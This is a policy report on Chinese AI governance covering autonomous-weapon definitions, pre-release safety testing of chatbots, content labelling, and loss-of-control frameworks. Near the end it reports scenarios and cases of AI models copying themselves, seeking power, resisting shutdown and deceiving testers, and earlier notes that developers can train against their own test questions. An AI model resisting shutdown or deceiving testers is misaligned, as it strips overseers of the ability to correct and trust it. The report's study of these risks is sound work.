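**Lethality** means a sufficient payload and the means to kill. This excludes an autonomous system that only jams radios, for example.

**Autonomy** means that no human intervenes or has control during "the entire process of executing a task". How many weapons meet this criterion depends on when the task begins. If it begins when an officer chooses the area and orders the launch, almost none do, because somebody always gives that order. Many more qualify if the task begins after launch.

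**Impossibility of termination** means that nobody can stop the operation once it has started. China does not say whether this refers to the weapon's design or to the situation in battle. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a drone that has a working recall command but cannot receive it while an enemy is jamming its radio.

**Indiscriminate killing** means the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is narrower than the usual legal definition, which covers weapons that the user cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Customary law already bans such weapons, so a treaty limited to weapons with this trait would mostly repeat that ban.

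**Evolution** means that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. Learning within limits that the designers foresaw would not count. But it is hard for anyone else to check what the designers expected, and a government could claim afterwards that it had expected the change. A reader of the online forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* asked in a comment how the trait would apply to AI systems that store memories outside the model or learn a task from a few examples. China itself asked for more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

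### Why it matters that all five must be present

The 2022 paper calls for a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks even one falls outside that call. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a failsafe to shut the weapon down would be enough to exclude it. Freezing the software at launch would also exclude it, because the weapon could no longer evolve.

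The paper leaves some room for a broader reading. It introduces the traits as "not limited to" the five listed, and it says that weapons with all five clearly pose grave risks but does not rule out that weapons with four do too. A Chinese negotiator could accept a wider ban without contradicting the text. But none of China's papers from 2018 to 2022 proposes banning a weapon with fewer traits, and the warning against general prohibitions suggests that China meant the test to require all five. The Lieber Institute article reads the test the same way and reports that China had not changed it through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

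The possible tests differ widely in how many combinations of traits they ban. Five traits, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A test that requires all five traits bans only one combination, while a test that requires at least one bans 31, including lethality alone, so it would ban an ordinary rifle. A more sensible test requires lethality and at least one other trait, which bans 15 of the 16 lethal combinations. These combinations are not equally likely in practice, so the counts don't measure how many real weapons each test would ban.

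Three invented weapons make the difference clearer.

- **A loitering munition with a recall command.** It circles over an area for an hour, looks for air-defence radars and dives on any it finds without asking permission. Its operator watches and can call it off.
- **A swarm confined to an area.** Fifty armed drones enter a square five kilometres wide and attack military vehicles for forty minutes. They have no radio link, so nobody can call them back, but they cannot leave the square.
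- **An armed patrol boat that learns after launch.** It spends a month at sea and revises its own model of what a hostile vessel looks like, in ways its designers did not foresee. Headquarters can shut it down by satellite.

| | Loitering munition | Confined swarm | Learning patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | No | Yes, after launch | No |
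| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No | No, at launch |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
| **Banned if all five are required** | No | No | No |
| **Banned if any one suffices** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Banned if lethal with any one other trait** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Acceptable in China's terms** | Yes, if it complies with IHL | No | Doubtful |

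The swarm falls between China's two categories. It is not banned, because it neither evolves nor attacks everything, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper does not say what should happen to such a weapon. Even if the drones mistook ambulances for military vehicles, their government could argue that they did not kill regardless of "conditions", because the boundary and the choice of target were conditions.

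The patrol boat might pass a review before launch and then learn to attack fishing boats. It would then be indiscriminate by any ordinary standard, but the ban still wouldn't cover it because it could be shut down by command. Its acceptability would depend on whether its government called a weapon that changes unpredictably "reliable".

The result for the loitering munition depends on how one reads "human intervention". In the table, the operator's ability to intervene counts as control. If only actual intervention counted, every flight in which the operator did not intervene would show the autonomy trait, and the munition would be banned under the test that requires lethality plus one other trait.

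But that test would ban artillery on the ground of impossible termination, because a crew cannot stop a shell after firing it. Few governments would accept this. One compromise would be to ban lethal autonomous weapons that either cannot be stopped or cannot comply with IHL. This would cover the swarm, while existing law would still govern artillery and the supervised munition.

### A ban on use and a ban on development

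In 2018, China's delegates proposed banning only the use of these weapons. Under such a treaty, a state could still design, test, manufacture and store them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 likewise banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, and several parties kept large stocks for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibited development, production and stockpiling, and set up inspections.

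China's 2022 paper probably kept to its 2018 position, though the wording is less clear. The paper refers to an instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without the word "use", which might suggest a broader ban. But it gives the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the example to follow, and that protocol forbids use and transfer but not development or production. On research, China asked countries only for "self-restraint".

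One practical reason to ban only the use of autonomous weapons is that the same airframe, sensors and software can serve a supervised drone and an unsupervised one. The difference may be a setting that inspectors could not verify for long. A ban on development could also affect civilian robotics, which China has repeatedly said it wants to protect. But if only use were banned, a government could have a weapon ready and deploy it as soon as it decided that the treaty no longer served it, giving other states little warning.

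### Does the definition protect China's own programmes?

Kania argued in 2018 that banning only weapons with all these traits might be symbolic and implicitly legitimise semi-autonomous and even fully autonomous weapons that lacked some of them. She noted that the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the day of the ban statement. The armed forces also used a broader definition at home. Their 2011 dictionary of military terms describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, whether or not it can be stopped or can evolve.

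Kania suggested that China might hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue, while keeping its own options open. She also doubted that the PLA would want uncontrollable weapons, because its commanders value centralised control and are reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom. If she is right, the PLA would give up almost nothing under China's proposed ban.

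The Lieber Institute article also objects that weapons just outside the ban may still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that a commander who supervised them only loosely would be harder to hold to account. It notes that other major powers disclose little about their own weapons reviews, so China's secrecy is not unusual. The article's claim that China insists on "meaningful human control" is less reliable, because China dismissed that phrase in 2016 and its 2021 and 2022 papers use only "human control".

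China replies that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. In 2016 it called a definition the "precondition" for further talks, and in 2022 it called one the key to any practical measure. In an October 2025 statement, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still wanted states to agree on characteristics and scope before negotiating a treaty. The concern is reasonable, because delegates who disagree about whether a ship's automatic defence gun is a LAWS will not agree on whether to ban LAWS, and a vague treaty would let each government exempt its own weapons.

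Chinese delegates have also denied that the definition is narrow. Some told academic researchers, in a study that *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes, that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the five traits describe a real danger that states should ban early, as they did with blinding lasers.

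The reply explains why states need a definition, but not why they need this one. They could agree on the meaning of all five traits and still ban weapons that have only two or three of them. The delegates' fear of weapons without human oversight does not explain why the definition requires evolution, since a weapon can lack oversight without learning anything. The definition is plainly narrow. It is plausible that China chose it to protect its programmes, but the evidence is circumstantial, and diplomats who sincerely worried about runaway machines could have written the same list.

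### Who drafted the position

Little is known about who proposed the five traits or how much say the PLA had. The foreign ministry prepares such papers, and Ambassador Li presented those of December 2021 and November 2022, but the 2016, 2021 and 2022 papers name no drafters.

*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces the position to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. Qiao-Franco and Bode argue that this competition leads China to repeatedly support a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what the ban would cover. The paper does not identify who wrote the text. No drafts have been published, as they were for the CAC's rules, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the requirement for all five traits came from diplomats, officers or engineers.

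## From 2023: testing generative AI before public release

Companies may file an ordinary algorithm after launch, but since 2023 the CAC has required them to test and file many chatbots and image generators before release. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. TC260 added pass marks for these tests in a technical document in February 2024, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set them since November 2025.

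### From draft to final measures

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and took comments until 10 May, as the law firm Zhong Lun notes in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》* (2023). The CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau appears to have written the draft, according to Sheehan, whereas its bureau for the rule of law online seems to have drafted the two earlier sets of rules on algorithms.

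The CAC approved a revised text at an internal meeting on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, according to the official promulgation notice. Six other bodies agreed to it: the state economic planner, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. All seven issued the measures on 10 July.

Companies, scholars and ordinary citizens could comment on the draft. Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun write in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the final text drew widely on this feedback. Another lawyer, Cai Peng, compares the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), which shows what changed but not who asked for each change.

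| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the mainland public | Services to the mainland public, with research and internal use expressly exempt |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
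| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users give their real names | Providers sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services with public-opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity |
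| Overreliance | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Profiling | No profiling from users' inputs and habits | No collection of unnecessary personal information |
| The measures' own fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The changes on accuracy and training data mattered most to developers. The draft required providers to guarantee results. Practically every provider would have been in breach from its first day, because a language model produces likely sequences of words and nobody can guarantee that each sentence is true. The final text instead requires providers to make an effort.

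Other changes removed protections for users. The final version dropped the draft's bans on profiling and on generating discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex, though it kept a general duty to prevent discrimination. Removing the real-name clause may have had less effect than it seems, because the clause only repeated a requirement of the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

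The exemption for research and internal use covers companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Duan and colleagues say it greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model, and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI to make their own staff more efficient. An official question-and-answer statement on the measures gives no separate reason for the exemption. It does cite Xi's instruction to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risk. He gave that instruction at a meeting of the Party's Politburo on 28 April, while the draft was open for comment.

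The exemption also means that developers must test only the models they release to the public. A laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally indefinitely without an assessment under these measures. That suits a system designed to control what the public reads, but it does not address accidents or misuse inside a laboratory.

### Which services the rules cover

A company has to determine whether it serves the mainland public and whether its service has public-opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity. Xie and Zhao analyze the harder cases in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an August 2023 commentary for Han Kun.

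A consumer chatbot clearly serves the public, and a model sold only to businesses may do so too if a client uses it to answer customers' questions. A release described as a test is still covered once enough people take part. Companies that offer another firm's model through their own app also count as providers, as do foreign companies whose services reach mainland users. The measures let the CAC have these foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

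Like the 2022 provisions, the measures do not define public-opinion attributes, so lawyers turn to the 2018 security assessment rules. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and similar services, and also cover anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or could mobilise people to act. Xie and Zhao advise a broad reading, under which a service may qualify simply because unspecified members of the public can use it, or because users can post and comment.

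App stores began to apply the rules before the measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 one leading store told developers that it was removing nearly a hundred apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the required permits. It cited the existing deep-synthesis rules.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

A covered service needs both an ordinary algorithm filing and the security assessment now known as the generative AI filing. According to Xie and Zhao, the algorithm filing usually took two to three months in 2023, although the legal limit was thirty working days. For a company with its own model, the security assessment runs roughly as follows.

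1. **The company tests its service.** It may do this itself or hire an outside assessor. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told companies to mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and to attach evidence. A company that missed a requirement could explain how it would meet it later, or show that another measure worked equally well.
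2. **Managers sign the report.** The 2024 document asked for the legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. One person could sign in two capacities.
3. **The company applies to the CAC office in its province.** Besides the report, it usually submits its user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials check the papers and try the service themselves.
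4. **The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC.** The national office can ask for changes or further tests.
5. **The CAC grants a filing number and publishes the entry.** The public list gives the service's name, the company, the province and the date, but no test results.

The measures require only a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and an algorithm filing. They do not set out the provincial and national stages, which developed from the CAC's practice. In August 2023, Xie and Zhao found no detailed rules for assessing generative AI, although companies were already going through demanding reviews. They also warned that the police and the industry ministry ran separate security assessments that might apply to the same product.

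The CAC has a lighter procedure, called registration, for applications that use another developer's filed model. If a travel company adds a chatbot to its app and sends each question to a filed model over the internet, it registers with its local CAC office. The company would have difficulty repeating the training-data checks because it has never seen the data. The app must display the underlying model's name and filing number.

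The division is less clear when a company retrains a filed model on its own material. The original test results may no longer describe how the model behaves, so there is a good case for a new filing. In its 2024 document, TC260 told anyone building a service on another company's model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard omits this clause, but that probably changed little for public apps, because they cannot register without a filed model.

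### The 31 risks

The national standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), was drafted by a group that included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It keeps the list of 31 risks that TC260 had used in 2024, in five groups. A company has to build a keyword list and banks of test questions around them, with these minimum numbers for each risk:

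| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Questions that test output, per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values": subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, other banned content | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
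| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets | 5 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy | 7 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | None set | 20 | None set |

The whole keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and companies update it weekly. The question bank for output needs at least 2,000 questions and monthly updates, and must cover every language and type of content the service offers.

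### Checks on the training data

The tests begin with the sources of the training data, which may be a website, a supplier or a public dataset. Before collecting from a source, a company takes a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and may not use it for training if the sample exceeds the same limit.

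The company then filters all its data and checks what remains. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be clean. Software examines at least 10% of the data of each type, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. In TC260's 2024 version, the 4,000 items came from the training data as a whole, so a developer whose model handled text and images could split one sample between them.

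Assessors also look for proof that the company was entitled to the data:

- For public datasets, they check the licences of at least 10%.
- For data that the company gathered itself, they check at least 1,000 items for collection records, and 100 of them for signs that the owner had forbidden copying.
- For bought data, they check the contracts and the seller's assurances in at least 10% of transactions.
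- For users' own inputs, they look for permission in at least 10% of the data or 1,000 items.
- For personal information, they check at least 1,000 items, or 10%, of the data known to contain it. They take a further 4,000 items from the whole collection to look for personal information that the company missed. They repeat both checks for sensitive personal information, which needs separate consent.

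In these checks, a single sampled item without a licence, permission or other legal basis makes the result non-compliant. Even without consent, the law permits reasonable use of some personal information that is already public.

The 2025 standard requires data from outside the mainland to be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. TC260's 2024 document prohibited training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard drops that sentence, though the filters would still remove much of the same material.

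### Checks on the answers

People put at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the model and judge its answers, and software does the same with at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 2024 version required separate tests by keyword and by classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories). The final text combines these tests into a single technical check.

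The standard defines the model's output as what the model produces before any other processing. A finished chatbot normally has filters around the model, so its users should see fewer bad answers than appear in the test.

Two more tests measure refusals. The company keeps a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw 300 from each set. To pass, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

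The questions that a chatbot must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least twenty questions on each subject. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political. If a user asks how the National People's Congress works, for example, the chatbot should answer. But the answer must also avoid the 31 risks, so the test can lead a company to train its chatbot to give approved answers as well as to reduce needless refusals.

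The thresholds differ in formal status. TC260's 2024 document put them all in its main text. SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft national standard published that May, kept the 5% limit on data sources in the main text but moved the sample sizes and pass rates to an annex "for reference". The final version returned the 90% rule for answers to the main text and left the 5% limit there. The other pass rates are still in the annex, which the official Chinese text marks as informative, but officials can still hold a company to them when they judge its filing.

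### One chatbot, threshold by threshold

Suppose a company has built a text-only chatbot and trained it on 50 million documents. It rejected one web forum as a data source because 6.2% of a sample was unlawful or harmful. Its results are as follows.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst data source it kept | No size set | At most 5% bad | 3.8% bad | Pass |
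| Documents judged by people | 4,000 | At least 96% clean | 3,868 clean (96.7%) | Pass |
| Documents judged by software | 10%, here 5 million | At least 98% clean | 4.94 million clean (98.8%) | Pass |
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 918 clean (91.8%) | Pass |
| Answers judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 936 clean (93.6%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 287 refused (95.7%) | Pass |
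| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) | Pass |

People found 82 bad answers in 1,000, a failure rate of 8.2%. If the questions were a random sample of all risky questions of the same kind, the true rate would probably be between 6.6% and 10.1% (a 95% confidence interval). The chatbot passed, but its true failure rate could be slightly above the 10% limit.

A worse model could also pass by luck. One with a true failure rate of 11% would give 100 or fewer bad answers about one time in six. At 12%, it would pass about 3% of the time. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. Our chatbot answered 13 that it should have refused, which is consistent with a true failure rate from 2.5% to 7.3%.

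A model can also pass overall while failing every question about one risk, because the standard sets no pass rate for individual risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only twenty about invasions of privacy, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten. Failing all ten would lower the model's score by one percentage point.

None of these figures measures the failure rate in ordinary use. The test consists of risky questions, and most people ask a chatbot about things like homework or recipes, so the everyday rate should be much lower. Someone who deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards might succeed far more often than 8.2% of the time. The company also writes its own questions and can make them easy. The standard encourages developers to train their models against a bank of risky questions and does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test. Officials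 therefore probably learn more from the CAC's own trials of a service, which use questions the company has not seen, than from the company's score.

The sample that people judged suggests that 2.8% to 3.9% of the 50 million training documents are bad, or roughly 1.4 to 2 million. Software flagged only 1.2%, so it evidently missed most of what people noticed. Even if assessors found no unlawful personal information in 4,000 documents, up to about 0.075% of the collection, or 37,500 documents, could still contain some.

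### What the standard added and dropped

The final standard is much longer than the 2024 document, mainly because it describes how to check each requirement. An assessor reads the company's policies, samples its logs, tries the interface and, in a few cases, interviews staff. Companies must now look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A new section covers models that run on a phone or other device, where a company cannot filter answers on its own servers. The device must have its own keyword filter, keep safety logs and receive updates.

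Several demands disappeared:

- In 2024, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for its use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document attached no test to this. Neither the draft nor the final standard repeats it, and China has since dealt with loss of control mainly in other documents.
- The 2024 document and the May draft both required companies to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure and stable. The final text does not.
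- Companies no longer have to guide a model towards "positive" content in every conversation.
- A user who entered unlawful or harmful prompts three times in a row, or five times in a day, was to face measures such as suspension. Companies now choose the number themselves and announce it.

### The standards on data and annotation

Two companion standards, also issued in April 2025, cover data preparation in more detail. GB/T 45652 covers the data used to train and fine-tune a model. GB/T 45674 covers annotation, in which people or software add labels and judgements to the examples a model learns from. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, had not found the final text of either standard by December 2025, and called such delays a step backward in transparency.

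The draft on training data, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would make each item traceable to its source. A company would label data from the internet with its web address, data from another organisation with the names of the dataset and its supplier, and data from users with the name of the service and the user's identification number. If the company fine-tuned its model on text written by another AI, it would record which version produced the text and when. It would also keep logs of how it collected and processed the data, and prepare for leaks and tampering.

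Such records would help a company find and remove a bad source after an incident. Investigators could also use them to identify which user supplied a particular sentence, so requiring traceable data creates a privacy risk.

GB/T 45654 itself contains the main duties on annotation. Companies train and test their annotators, and the person who labels an item may not also review it. In functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, reviewers sample each batch, send it back if it is inaccurate, and discard it if it contains unlawful or harmful material. In safety annotation, which teaches a model to respond more safely, a reviewer has to approve every item. TC260's 2024 document also told companies to give annotators enough time for each task, but the final standard leaves this out.

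### Labels on AI-generated content

The Interim Measures already required providers to label images and video under the deep-synthesis rules. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued fuller labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.

The rules call for two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as words on an image or a spoken notice in a recording, and shows people that AI produced the content. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic and which service made it. A provider may give a user a file without the visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

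Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata for a hidden label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, they must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and must check the apps' labelling. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

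This system works best when people follow the rules. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove metadata, and a fraudster can use a foreign or private model that adds no label. The platform then has to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes. But labels should help viewers recognise much of the synthetic material that ordinary users share without meaning to deceive.

### Political control and the protection of users

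Critics say this testing exists mainly to keep chatbots politically obedient. CSET wrote that the May 2024 draft "primarily focuses" on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. In a law journal article, Zou and Zhang likewise find that the Interim Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. Sheehan described information control as a central goal of all three of China's early sets of AI rules, but added that they contain many other notable provisions.

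The list of risks only partly supports the critics. Subversion, separatism and harm to the national image are political offences, and China defines some others, such as extremism and false information, broadly enough to punish dissent. But most of the 31 risks concern discrimination, commercial wrongs or harm to individuals. CSET's own examples of content that the Party dislikes include pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which many democracies also restrict.

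The numbers in the tests better support the critics. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each risk under "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for privacy, copyright or danger to health. The questions that a model must refuse only have to cover the first two groups. A company could therefore meet the minimums without testing whether its chatbot refuses to help a stalker find someone's address. No minimum specifically covers instructions for a biological weapon either, though a company could choose to include them under terrorism or national security.

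Users also receive some protection that has little to do with politics. Companies must let them opt out of having what they type used for training, and the option must be within four clicks of the main screen. Assessors check that it works. Companies must also explain the service's limits, say what personal information they collect, answer complaints within a stated time, and let parents limit their children's use. Services for medical advice, counselling or finance need safeguards that match the risk.

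However, assessors judge most of these duties by reading documents or looking at a screen. The standard does not require them to measure, for example, how often a counselling chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. It also makes some disclosures optional, including which underlying model a service uses. The final Interim Measures similarly weakened the draft's clauses on profiling and overreliance but kept its ban on subversive content intact.

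The critics are therefore right about the tests' priorities, but the tests could have other uses. To meet the standard, a developer must examine its sources, record permissions and try thousands of hostile questions before launch. Those habits could help with other dangers if regulators asked for them. It is harder to establish whether companies really do the work. In the introduction to its translation of the final standard, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

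## From 2024: planning for loss of human control over AI

China's early AI rules dealt mainly with the content that AI systems showed the public. Since 2024, the Party, the regulators and several research institutes have also planned for AI that escapes its operators' control or helps someone make a weapon. Most of these plans are advisory, so companies can ignore them without penalty.

The Chinese term for loss of control (失控) has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University. The glossary gives the term two aspects: a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer it. An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files could fit the first description. A Chinese official who warns of "loss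 of control" may therefore mean an ordinary malfunction, a threat to human survival, or anything in between.

### What the leadership said

In October 2023 Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles addressed to other governments. It called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024) notes in *人工智能风险治理报告*. It also called on developers to keep AI under human control, but it created no duties in China.

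The Central Committee's decision of July 2024, a long programme of reforms, called for a system of AI safety supervision but did not explain what the system should do. The call appears in a passage on public safety, close to food and drug safety and biosecurity. The decision deals with generative AI separately, in a passage on managing the internet. This suggests that the leadership had begun to think of AI as a possible source of accidents as well as unwelcome content.

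The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security on a list of areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That may read too much into it, because the list also includes network data security, where most incidents cause no deaths.

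Xi's own words that April are better evidence. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, holds regular study sessions with outside experts. At one on AI, Xi said China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. In 2018 he had said only that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, without naming systems to ensure it.

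In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he said there that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch for risks both in the technology itself and from its use. The 2021 ethics code already contained the phrase about human control, but ministries pay far more attention to a statement from Xi than to a code from an expert committee under one ministry.

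### The scientists who pressed the case

Several of China's best-known computer scientists had argued for years that advanced AI might become uncontrollable. In October 2023, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026. Participants in London warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

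Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an earlier statement, from September 2024, calling on governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Xi used similar language seven months later.

Zheng Nanning had the most direct access, having briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. In July he warned publicly that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Around the time of the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. What Zheng told the Politburo in private is unknown. The order of events fits the idea that the scientists influenced policy, but Xi's advisers could have reached the same view from foreign news.

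The concern has also appeared at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student there, wrote about designing against an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), which proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems.

Others in the system are less worried. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that very general AI could escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, supplies much of the English-language evidence on this debate. It also works to get severe risks taken seriously in China, so its choice of what to report may make concern about them look more widespread than it is.

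### The Governance Framework of 2024

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's Global Initiative, as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) explains. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes TC260's framework as China's first with "substantial treatment" of risks from the most advanced models.

Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased data or a model that nobody can explain, and those that arise when people use it. Near the end of the second group, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and might then compete with humans for control. This scenario would have been out of place in the CAC's earlier rules.

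TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their functions and uses, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacity passed "a certain threshold", which it did not specify. Registration by capacity would have covered powerful models that the public never used, which the generative AI measures do not cover.

### Version 2.0 and the sudden leap

On 15 September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 of the framework. It kept the overall structure and added a third class of risk, derivative risks, covering wider effects on jobs, ethics and society. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle.

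TC260 also changed the loss-of-control scenario so that AI first makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and only then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. If this happens, regulators cannot count on smaller accidents to warn them, so safeguards must be ready before anyone knows they are needed.

Version 2.0 added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily quoted a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He said the framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

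The measures advanced less than the warnings. Version 2.0 gave three criteria for grading a risk: where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It acknowledged that AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that anyone can misuse an open-source model. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about both open-source misuse and loss of control. But on loss of control, TC260 called for more consensus on tackling the problem together, which doesn't help a developer decide when to stop training a model.

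The framework influences practice through later documents. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a plan for a system of AI safety standards to implement version 1.0. A risk listed in the framework may become a test in a standard a year or two later. It may also be dropped, as the warning about AI that copies itself was before TC260's test document became a national standard.

### Version 3.0: from scenario to incident

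TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, and the CAC published the bilingual text on its website. The main changes across the three versions are these:

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk classes** | Inherent; from application | Adds derivative risks | Keeps all three; gives AI agents and robots their own entries |
| **Loss of control** | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Adds reported cases of models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
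| **Grading** | Proposed | Three criteria | Five levels |
| **Notable measures** | Register systems above an unstated threshold | Life-cycle safeguards; consensus on loss of control | Safety checks during training; regulatory sandboxes; a management scheme for agents |

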